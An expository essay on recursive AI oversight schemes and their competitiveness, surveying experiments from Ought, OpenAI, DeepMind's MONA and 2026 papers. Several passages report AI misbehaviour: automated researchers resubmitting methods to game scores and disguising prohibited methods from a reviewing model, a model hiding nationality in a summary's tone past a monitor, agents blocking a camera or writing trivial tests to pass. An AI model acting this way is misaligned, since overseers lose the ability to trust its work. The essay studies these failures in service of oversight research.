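In late 2018, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay, an experiment described in Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a window for code. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier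 work took over, until somebody's program produced the right answer. The players had to divide the problem themselves as they worked.

The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, all 40 would take 13 to 60 hours, so individuals might well have solved most of them in the same 48 hours. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay, because 15 of the problems never had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

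Some chains worked well. On one problem, players built on each other's code and soon found the answer. On another, they got within 0.00000001 of it, which still counted as wrong. The longest chain, which had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours, failed, probably in part because one faulty line of code marked a number's first digit as unused. The program was too complex for anyone to find the fault in ten minutes.

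One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That job didn't require understanding the full problem, but an earlier player had to understand enough of it to see that the test would be useful.

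A critic of HCH later passed on a bleaker account from another participant, who said that the notes hardly helped and that people kept repeating work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This can't be true of every success, since at least one chain built on earlier code. But where it did happen, the success was due to one good programmer rather than the relay.

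A defender of HCH had expected the relay to struggle before anyone played. He assumed that one person would need five hours for a harder puzzle, about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes, and predicted that a relay would take more than fifty times as long. That would mean more than 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. The whole trial contained only 48 hours of work, so it could not test his prediction. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, especially if each player had 30 minutes. Anyone who already thought ten minutes was too short therefore has little reason to think less of HCH because of this result. Goldhaber also thought the trial showed little about the larger question, since the choice of problems, the players or the software could each have caused the failures.

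### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought also tried dividing up evaluation, as recursive reward modelling requires. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. Either way, the expert argued for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges had not read the review, and each judgement covered one step. The group accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. In this trial, unlike the relay, someone who knew the whole text decided how to divide the task.

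Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. As a group, judges given arguments with subclaims, which averaged about four steps, accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for arguments that had quotations but no subclaims. However, Ought chose the pass mark for each kind of argument after seeing the results, which makes both figures look better. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of pass mark mattered a lot. With three other settings, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought could not show that adding subclaims made a real difference.

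Many mistakes came from context that didn't fit into a short quotation. One expert argued for the false claim that a film was about high school activists, and quoted passages where Ebert called the characters kids and brats. Ebert meant that they were immature adults. Hints of this appeared throughout the review, including a mention that one of them had finished college, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression.

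In another case, the subclaims showed that Ebert was excited that a film banned in China was spreading, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that he was glad its political statements had spread, but he was excited about its art. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to support the main claim. The second expert couldn't point this out either, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that support was missing. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not yet tested these changes.

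### Two early experiments with models

In their toy experiments on amplification, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program to split each question into smaller ones. In one problem, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where a particular item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. The program can look up the result of one shuffle. To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, it queries the model for the position after six, queries it again for the position six shuffles later, and looks up the last shuffle. The model first learns to answer for two or three shuffles, then for larger numbers as its answers for smaller ones become reliable.

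Amplification learned all five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the problem. If real tasks needed similar numbers, people could supply the examples. But each division in the experiment followed a simple known rule, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

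*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to summarising whole novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, while the model, a version of GPT-3, could process perhaps 1,500 at once. A fixed rule cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries without having to read the book. By one estimate, collecting the same kind of feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

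Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books it had not seen. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as did some human summaries, but the model's summaries were on average significantly worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were lower than scores for any single level of the work, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

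The division itself caused some of these mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only part of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. A theme can also disappear if it builds up through many hints, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn where to divide a book, but doubted that this would solve the problem of scattered hints.

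The experiment also allows a rare direct comparison between imitating people and learning from their judgements. The largest models did significantly better after reinforcement learning on people's comparisons than after imitation alone. But the models given reinforcement learning had also received more training data, so Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test on short passages with a smaller model. Training on 10,000 example summaries and 10,000 comparisons worked better than training on 20,000 example summaries, and a comparison took people about a third as long as writing a summary. This supports the case for recursive reward modelling, at least on a task where people can easily tell which of two results is better.

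### A million steps without a mistake

More recent work has shown that models can carry out extremely long tasks if somebody else defines the steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models of the time usually failed once the puzzle had more than five or six disks.

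Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call to a language model, which sees only what it needs for that move. The system keeps asking for answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. It also throws out answers with a faulty format, because a model that makes a formatting mistake may have reasoned badly too. If the model gets a move right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the vote picks the right move with probability

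1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle for a model that gets 99% of moves right, assuming that its mistakes are independent.

| Lead needed to win the vote (k) | Expected wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,500 | Practically none |
| 2 | About 107 | Practically none |
| 3 | About 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | About 0.01 | 99% |

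Reaching a lead of four votes takes only about four model calls per move, so reliability requires only modest computation. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that had no special training in reasoning.

This is strong evidence that errors need not pile up in a divided task. But voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Suppose the model gets a hard step right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. Requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes then reduces the chance of a right answer to about 16%. A step that needs an unusual insight would probably be like this, since most copies of the model would miss it in the same way.

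Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance to treat each move in this puzzle as one step. Writing an economic policy has no equally obvious unit, and they describe finding good ways to divide a task automatically as a separate open question.

### Learning when to delegate

Two papers from 2026 have models choose the division. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train a model that can start a new copy of itself, give the copy a task in its own words and use the result. The copy can do the same. Training rewards each copy separately, with

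reward = own success + λ × average success of the copies it started.

If λ is 0.4, a copy that completes its task and starts four others, two of which succeed, gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Without averaging, a copy could get a higher reward by delegating more. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful copies instead, the model started many copies on easy, pointless tasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

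The experiment compared training a recursive agent, which could delegate tasks to copies of itself, with training a single agent that could not delegate. One test was a crafting game in which most items have to be made from other items. The models trained only on recipes four to six levels deep. On recipes seven to nine levels deep, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%, even though the single agent had enough memory for the whole task. The recursive agent also finished these tasks 2.5 times faster, because its copies could work at the same time.

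The gains were smaller on less orderly tasks. On research questions that required searching the web, the recursive agent answered 20 of 50 correctly and the single agent 12. Each search usually depended on the result of the one before, so copies could rarely work in parallel. On questions that both agents answered, the single agent took about five steps and the recursive agent about 121, which made it 18 times slower. Some of the recursive agent's advantage may therefore have come from doing far more work rather than from dividing it well.

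The model learned to adjust its divisions. It used more levels for deeper recipes, and usually just one for long transcripts, which it cut into chunks. But these divisions were fairly easy to find; in the crafting game, each recipe lists the items to make next. Gandhi and colleagues point out that their subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, whereas real work often needs different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, testing and combining results. They also trained a separate model for each kind of task, so the experiments don't show whether skill at dividing one kind carries over to another.

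Rewarding copies of a model for completing their tasks also doesn't account for whether they were given the right tasks. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train one model with separate rewards for dividing, solving and judging.

1. Before a copy starts work, its parent writes weighted criteria for success. For a copy told to make four planks, these might be having four planks (70%) and not wasting wood (30%). A copy that made the planks but got half marks for waste would score 0.85.
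2. To train the model to write good criteria, the researchers run several attempts at the same subtask and find out which succeeded, using a program or another model. The parent's criteria earn more reward if they rank the successes above the failures.
3. When the whole task succeeds, each act of delegation earns a reward equal to its share of the work at the bottom of the tree. If 6 of 10 bottom-level jobs came from one delegation, it earns 0.6. If the whole task fails, no delegation earns anything.

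Lyu and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on the crafting game and on a simulated world where agents have to coordinate. The table shows what percentage of the two harder kinds of task each version completed.

| Version | Crafting, hard | Crafting, extreme | Shared world, hard | Shared world, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
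| Untrained model allowed to delegate | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 70 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Rewards for solving and judging only | 80 | 12 | 46 | 5 |
| Rewards for dividing, solving and judging | 79 | 6 | 54 | 23 |

Being able to delegate barely helped a model that had not learned how to do it. Learning to write better criteria raised average success by about 9 percentage points in the shared world and 3 in crafting. In crafting, the model's own scores were a better training signal than those of a leading outside model.

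The reward for dividing helped most in the shared world, where one agent's work often affects another's. It made no clear difference on average in crafting, where each recipe already lays out the parts. The pattern is encouraging because interactions between parts are a major obstacle to dividing tasks. But the reward only measures how much of a successful tree came from each delegation, and doesn't compare the division with a better one that the model never tried.

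Even in the best results in the table, models failed to solve 77% of extreme tasks in the shared world and 88% of those in crafting. The experiment allowed three levels of delegation and twenty steps per agent, which may explain some of these failures. Lyu and colleagues also needed verified outcomes to train the criteria, and a program could always check whether the whole task had succeeded. They leave open whether a model could learn to judge its own subtasks when nobody can check the final result, which is the situation recursive oversight is meant for.

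### Safe agents in unsafe teams

Success at a task doesn't show that a group of agents behaves well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that behave safely alone can behave less safely in a team. Much of the reason was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures that affected the whole system. When such failures came up, the agents more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as someone else's job.

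More capable models did not clearly do better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another. Having agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help either. Teams did return to the behaviour of a single agent when a particular agent was made responsible for the safety of the whole system, or when a coordinator published a document of safety requirements.

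Christiano had already accepted that a system can have well-meaning parts without being well-meaning as a whole, and these results are a practical example. They also suggest that developers could partly fix this problem in HCH by building a safety role into the procedure that every copy follows. But whoever has that role must know enough about the whole task to notice when separate pieces are dangerous together, and perhaps nobody does in a tree where each person sees only one small question.

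### More than the best member could do?

A group can go beyond its best member by doing more of the same work, or by producing something that member could not have produced even with more time. The groups in Ought's two trials did neither. In the relay trial, one player working alone could probably have solved most of the problems in an hour or two. In the film review trial, the expert who wrote each argument already knew whether the claim was true, and the judges together did worse than the expert.

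In the early machine experiments, dividing a task let a model do more than it could in a single call, but not more than people could do. The hand-written rules for the toy problems could have solved them without any learning, though inefficiently. A novel was too long for GPT-3 to process in a single call, but a person could read it and usually write a better summary than the model's.

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the divided system solved a problem that a single agent could not. This is a fair description of the language models they discuss, but they also acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle. A single small model would usually get each of the million moves right, so the system's achievement was reliability over a very long series of easy steps.

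The crafting results of Gandhi and colleagues come closer to showing a new ability. When they limited each agent's memory, the single agent solved none of the hard tasks, while the recursive agent solved 88%. Giving the single agent ample memory raised its score only to 20%, so memory explains just part of the difference. The recursive agent had learned a method that also worked on deeper recipes than any in its training, though each step was still an ordinary use of a recipe. On the long transcripts, copies of a model with 30 billion parameters together scored 0.32, while three leading models from 2025 scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Dividing the task made up for much of the difference between the weaker model and the stronger ones, but the weaker model still scored lower.

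Lyu and colleagues report similar gains on extreme tasks. Their agents completed some plans that no single agent completed, but a plan can be too long for one agent even if that agent could have had every idea in it. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied lost something that their members had when they worked alone.

None of these tasks required a concept that was new to everyone involved. To test for that, researchers would need a problem that a single copy fails to solve even when it does as much total work as the group. The problem also couldn't come with recipes, chapters or moves that suggest how to divide it. Researchers would also need a reliable way to recognise a correct solution, which is easiest in mathematics and programming.

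## Can systems overseen this way compete with unaided ones?

During 2026, AI systems found mathematical ideas that were new to everyone, without a tree of human consultants. A developer who wants more such ideas may see little reason to pay for recursive oversight. If valuable work needs ideas that an oversight scheme can't reach, developers who keep to the scheme will lose that work to developers who drop it, and the most capable systems may then have the least oversight.

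Hubinger therefore judges proposals on competitiveness as well as safety. Building nothing is safe, he writes, in that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it also doesn't change what would have happened anyway. The performance competitiveness of imitative amplification depends on what HCH can do. The method should succeed if a person can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones, but it fails if the work people want from advanced AI depends on flashes of insight that trees of humans can't replicate. Only the trained people whose answers the developer would collect need to be able to break tasks down this way. The argument over Ramanujan suggests that it is hard to tell whether even they can.

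Hubinger expects imitation of human language, including images and video, to work well for general decision-making but not for fine motor control, so a company that builds robots would have reason to abandon the method early. The trained model must also reach the tree's answers with far less computation, because running the tree itself would be impractical. In one version of the method, a human regularly uses an earlier model to help inspect the new one for signs of deception. If training produces models too opaque to inspect, they may never pass, while a competitor that skips the inspections can continue training.

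### X and only X

Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect careful developers to fall behind. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run a program and count its moves, so it is easy to train a model to write programs that solve the cube in few moves. But such a program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. No simple test measures whether a program solves the cube and does nothing harmful besides. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the property that people can easily check.

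More testing of the same kind wouldn't solve it. If a program sent signals in one run out of a million, 10,000 test runs would miss them 99% of the time.

A team that wants X and only X has to solve new research problems before it can start training, while a team that cares only about X can train on the test at once. Yudkowsky didn't consider these problems insoluble, but he found it very plausible, without offering a calculation, that they and the other difficulties of making AI safe would add two years to development. If that figure is roughly right, a developer would need a two-year lead to offset the delay.

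Yudkowsky saw imitation as a way around the problem. An exact imitation of a person has only that person's properties, so nobody needs to look for other, hidden ones. However, he thought exact imitation was usually harder than outperforming the original. Building a Go program that would beat Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century player, is easier than building one whose games scholars can't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

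An inexact copy may still be safe, depending on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent. But a copy that merely passes as human when examined could have any harmful property that the examiners can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer, with some access to the weaker system's thinking, could recognise harmful side effects. Other methods would search for situations in which the system was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said proof that either was impossible would largely convince him he was doomed. Imitative amplification therefore still carries the burden Yudkowsky describes, because its developers would also have to build and run these checks.

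### New ideas in mathematics

We would expect unaided systems to do best in mathematics, because a proof leaves little room for harmful additions and its readers mainly need it to be valid, which a program can check. The results of 2026 support this expectation.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, and AI refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. The algorithm also counts a 3-SAT formula's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether it has any. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. There is also a version of the result in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. An OpenAI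 model independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

Both models had probably learned from human ratings at some stage, so they may not be fully unaided. But nobody supplied or approved the steps that led Claude to the algorithm.

People needed help to read OpenAI's proof. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, the company asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead the work of understanding and checking it. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to help examine its refutation. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They also planned a working group to write a proof that people could read in full.

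OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Two days later, Fortnow pointed readers of Computational Complexity to proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and turning sketches into formal proofs. So people understood the discovery well enough to find other proofs, in this case with AI help.

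Some AI proofs have been harder to absorb. In September, *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still unpacking OpenAI's nearly incomprehensible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. On 20 November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that a human proof had emerged while mathematicians were still verifying the AI one.

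None of this proves that a consultation tree would have failed, because nobody tried one on 3-SAT. The short later proofs show that people can follow the argument one step at a time, but the people who wrote them already knew that the hypothesis was false, which made it much easier to decide what to look for. Specialists didn't find the algorithm in 27 years, and the AI systems found it first. For a developer choosing a training method, that matters more than the possibility that an enormous tree would eventually have found it.

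The results are more encouraging for recursive reward modelling, which also lets a model propose anything. Rare good ideas can get lost among the bad ones that a human judge accepts by mistake, but a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In an account of an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic describes how a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns that function. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents, and found a new lower bound.

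The second attempt divided a task among copies of a model, which took the place of the people in HCH. Unaided rivals can therefore also gain whatever a developer gains by dividing work. A developer would need another reason to pay for human members, such as making the system safer.

People also have to judge whether a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement in OpenAI's Lean proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the whole proof, and a person with an assistant can do this sort of job well.

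Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is useful. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every combination unless a formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store. The theorem is valuable for what theorists can learn from it, and they had to judge that themselves.

This success is hard to transfer to work that has no proof checker. People can use a proof they don't understand if it passes the checker. A company could ask an AI for a billion economic policies, but it couldn't run a program to discard the bad ones or to check one that nobody understands. Trying a policy out can do lasting damage, and a good result may be due to luck.

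Developers can use different training methods for different tasks. A company could train a model on proofs with a proof checker and on policy advice with assisted human judges, without giving up any performance in mathematics. But a single general model usually learns from all of this training, and habits it picks up from pursuing a score may carry over to work that people have to judge.

### Research with and without a score

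AI research includes both kinds of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 with human experts. Both groups tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as flattering users, giving in to manipulative requests and making unsupported claims. Public tests exist for all ten.

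Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the automated researchers' results.

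An automated researcher also cost only about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they trained on, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without trying it out. The automated figure is also inflated, because it is the best of about 150 scored methods and some methods score well by luck. Still, being able to try 150 methods is a real advantage, and a reliable score makes that possible.

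Most of the winning ideas were familiar. For flattery, 98% of the methods had a model learn from its own non-flattering answers, which built on published work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning methods for two faults became much more novel than the human ideas. They did at least as well on the scores the researchers were trying to raise. But in a broader test of simulated conversations, the novel method was much better for one fault and worse for the other. The automated researchers won mainly by testing familiar ideas quickly, and a consultation tree with access to the same chips and scores could do that too.

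In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's safety score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. The experiment resembles a round of recursive reward modelling, except that an automated test replaced the assisted human judge. Chen and colleagues warn that such tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use.

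Some automated researchers cheated even though their methods were scored. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans, for example by disguising a prohibited method. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

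They limit their conclusions to faults that people can already measure. They cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous when their work is hard to supervise, because their errors may get past flawed human judgement. They also expect the remaining faults to become slower to test. Some may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Safety research could then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

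*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a wider pattern of this kind, a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Judging safety proposals seems to be one of the open-ended tasks that AI does less well, because models seldom agreed with experts in *TASTE*.

Unaided systems are also hard to train for open-ended work. A developer who stops using human judges still needs something to train on, such as profits, user ratings or a test that measures part of the task. The system may then score very well on that measure while doing the work badly. Customers who see only the score may still prefer that system, so an overseen system could lose in the market even when it does the work better.

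### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

An experiment at Google DeepMind produced such a case on a small scale. In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method that gives up some of what a search can find in return for plans that make sense to the overseer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent choose each step to maximise

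immediate reward + expected rewards from all later steps.

With MONA, the agent instead maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. MONA resembles approval-based amplification, in which the assisted human also judges one answer at a time.

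The made-up numbers below show what the method gains and loses. An agent has to choose the first step of a plan.

| First step | Usefulness the overseer foresees | Total reward the plan would later receive | What the plan is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin a familiar plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Begin a brilliant plan that looks pointless | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block the sensor that measures success | 0 | 2 | 0 |

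Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to block the sensor. If the developers find out and protect the sensor, it trains the agent to follow the brilliant plan instead. MONA trains the agent to follow the familiar plan in both cases. This prevents the tampering without relying on anyone to notice it, but the agent never learns the brilliant plan.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings designed to allow cheating over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received a reward for valid tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but far too simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality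 tests. The rewards available at each step were the same with both methods.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the researchers' made-up data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

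The third was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box went in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA stopped working when Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on results. In the loan setting, they replaced the overseer's estimate with the outcome of letting a fixed model finish the task. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of its summary. So the overseer has to judge whether a step seems good rather than rely on seeing its results.

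The method also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. A model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers, and an agent could mislead the overseer about how useful its next step will be. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers make each step as large as they can evaluate accurately, and use other kinds of oversight within each step.

The MONA paper acknowledges that the method will probably make systems less capable in some ways. A move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA, because the move's value surprised the experts. The paper therefore doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, whose failures do limited damage. It expects MONA to be more useful when AI is much better than people at finding strategies and nobody can rely on noticing the bad ones.

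These experiments are good evidence that the method works as intended, but they provide little evidence about how much performance it sacrifices, because none of the three settings contained a valuable strategy that the overseer couldn't have foreseen. In the grid, the researchers did add random errors to the overseer's estimates. As the errors grew, agents needed to plan further ahead to do well.

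How much performance MONA loses depends on how much the overseer can foresee, and assistants could help with that. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to use forecasts, competitions or even whole research projects to estimate the value of one step. They also expect MONA to go beyond imitation, since an overseer can approve a good step they wouldn't have thought of. MONA can therefore probably go further than HCH, but not as far as full recursive reward modelling.

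Christiano described the same choice in a 2023 discussion of Leike's plans. If people judge proposed actions, the system can't use knowledge they lack, so it becomes less competitive. If they judge outcomes, a capable system may get its highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or the reward itself. At the time, he thought judging each step was competitive in most areas, but that the gap could grow quickly. He also suggested a large gap would be a warning sign, because it would mean the model understood things about the world that its overseers did not.

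### Mixing imitation with an outcome reward

A developer could also combine the two. One proposal Hubinger describes adds a reinforcement-learning reward to imitative amplification. The model learns to give the answers Amp(M) would give, to score well on some outcome, and to avoid anything the assisted human thinks might be catastrophic. The outcome reward could supply skills that people can't demonstrate, such as fine motor control, and perhaps some of the missing flashes of insight.

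How much it supplies depends on the weight it gets. In one common way of combining imitation with reward, the model pays a penalty for giving answers more often than the system it imitates would. If p(x) is the chance that Amp(M) gives answer x, r(x) is the reward for x, and β is the strength of the penalty, then the best the model can do is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

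p(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

Suppose that Amp(M) would give a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, and that this answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. If β is 0.1, the trained model gives the brilliant answer about 2% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time. So halving β can turn an idea that people would almost never have into the system's usual answer. But if p(x) is zero, no reward is large enough to make the model produce the idea.

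The same formula applies to answers that only seem good. If Amp(M) would also give a misleading answer once in a million attempts, and that answer earns the same reward of 1, then with β at 0.05 the model gives the good answer and the misleading one about half the time each. The developer can't favour the good answer by changing the weight, only by improving the reward or relying on the assisted human's check for catastrophes. The hybrid lets a developer decide how far to go beyond imitation, but going beyond it still depends on the quality of the judgement.

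### How much parity is needed?

A system can be worth building even if it doesn't match its rivals at everything. In the same discussion, Leike expected that closely supervising every stage of a system's work would make it somewhat less competitive and might take much more human time. He didn't think a moderate loss would be much of a problem for automated alignment research, because that work doesn't have to compete in a market. A laboratory studying how to make the next model safe can use a slower assistant as long as its results are good and arrive in time, whereas a company selling legal advice may lose its customers to a slightly better product.

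Wei Dai questioned this plan, arguing that developers should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build an AI researcher as capable as a person. If their safety method failed, they would have a dangerous system, or be very close to having one, with no way to control it. The plan also assumes that overseen systems can do the research that matters most. Much of that research is open-ended and has no score, and nobody yet knows how much worse a system does at it when limited to what its judges understand.

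What counts as "in time" depends on the developer's lead. If oversight makes every stage of development take 25% longer, work that a rival finishes in two years takes two and a half, and a developer with a six-month lead will have used all of it by the end. If oversight doubled the time, the same lead would be gone after work that takes the rival six months.

Several proposals from 2026 would make the lead less important. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed laws that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If every developer had to wait, a careful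 one could use the time for inspections without falling behind. It could still fall behind rivals the law didn't cover, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, oppose the plan.

A shared delay helps with training competitiveness, but it wouldn't help if a consultation tree could never reach certain ideas. A proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), would do more for that problem. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. An overseen system would then have to match only what the current limit allowed. Unaided systems would have to stop there too, unless their developers could show that they were safe, which is difficult when nobody can evaluate a system's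 ideas.
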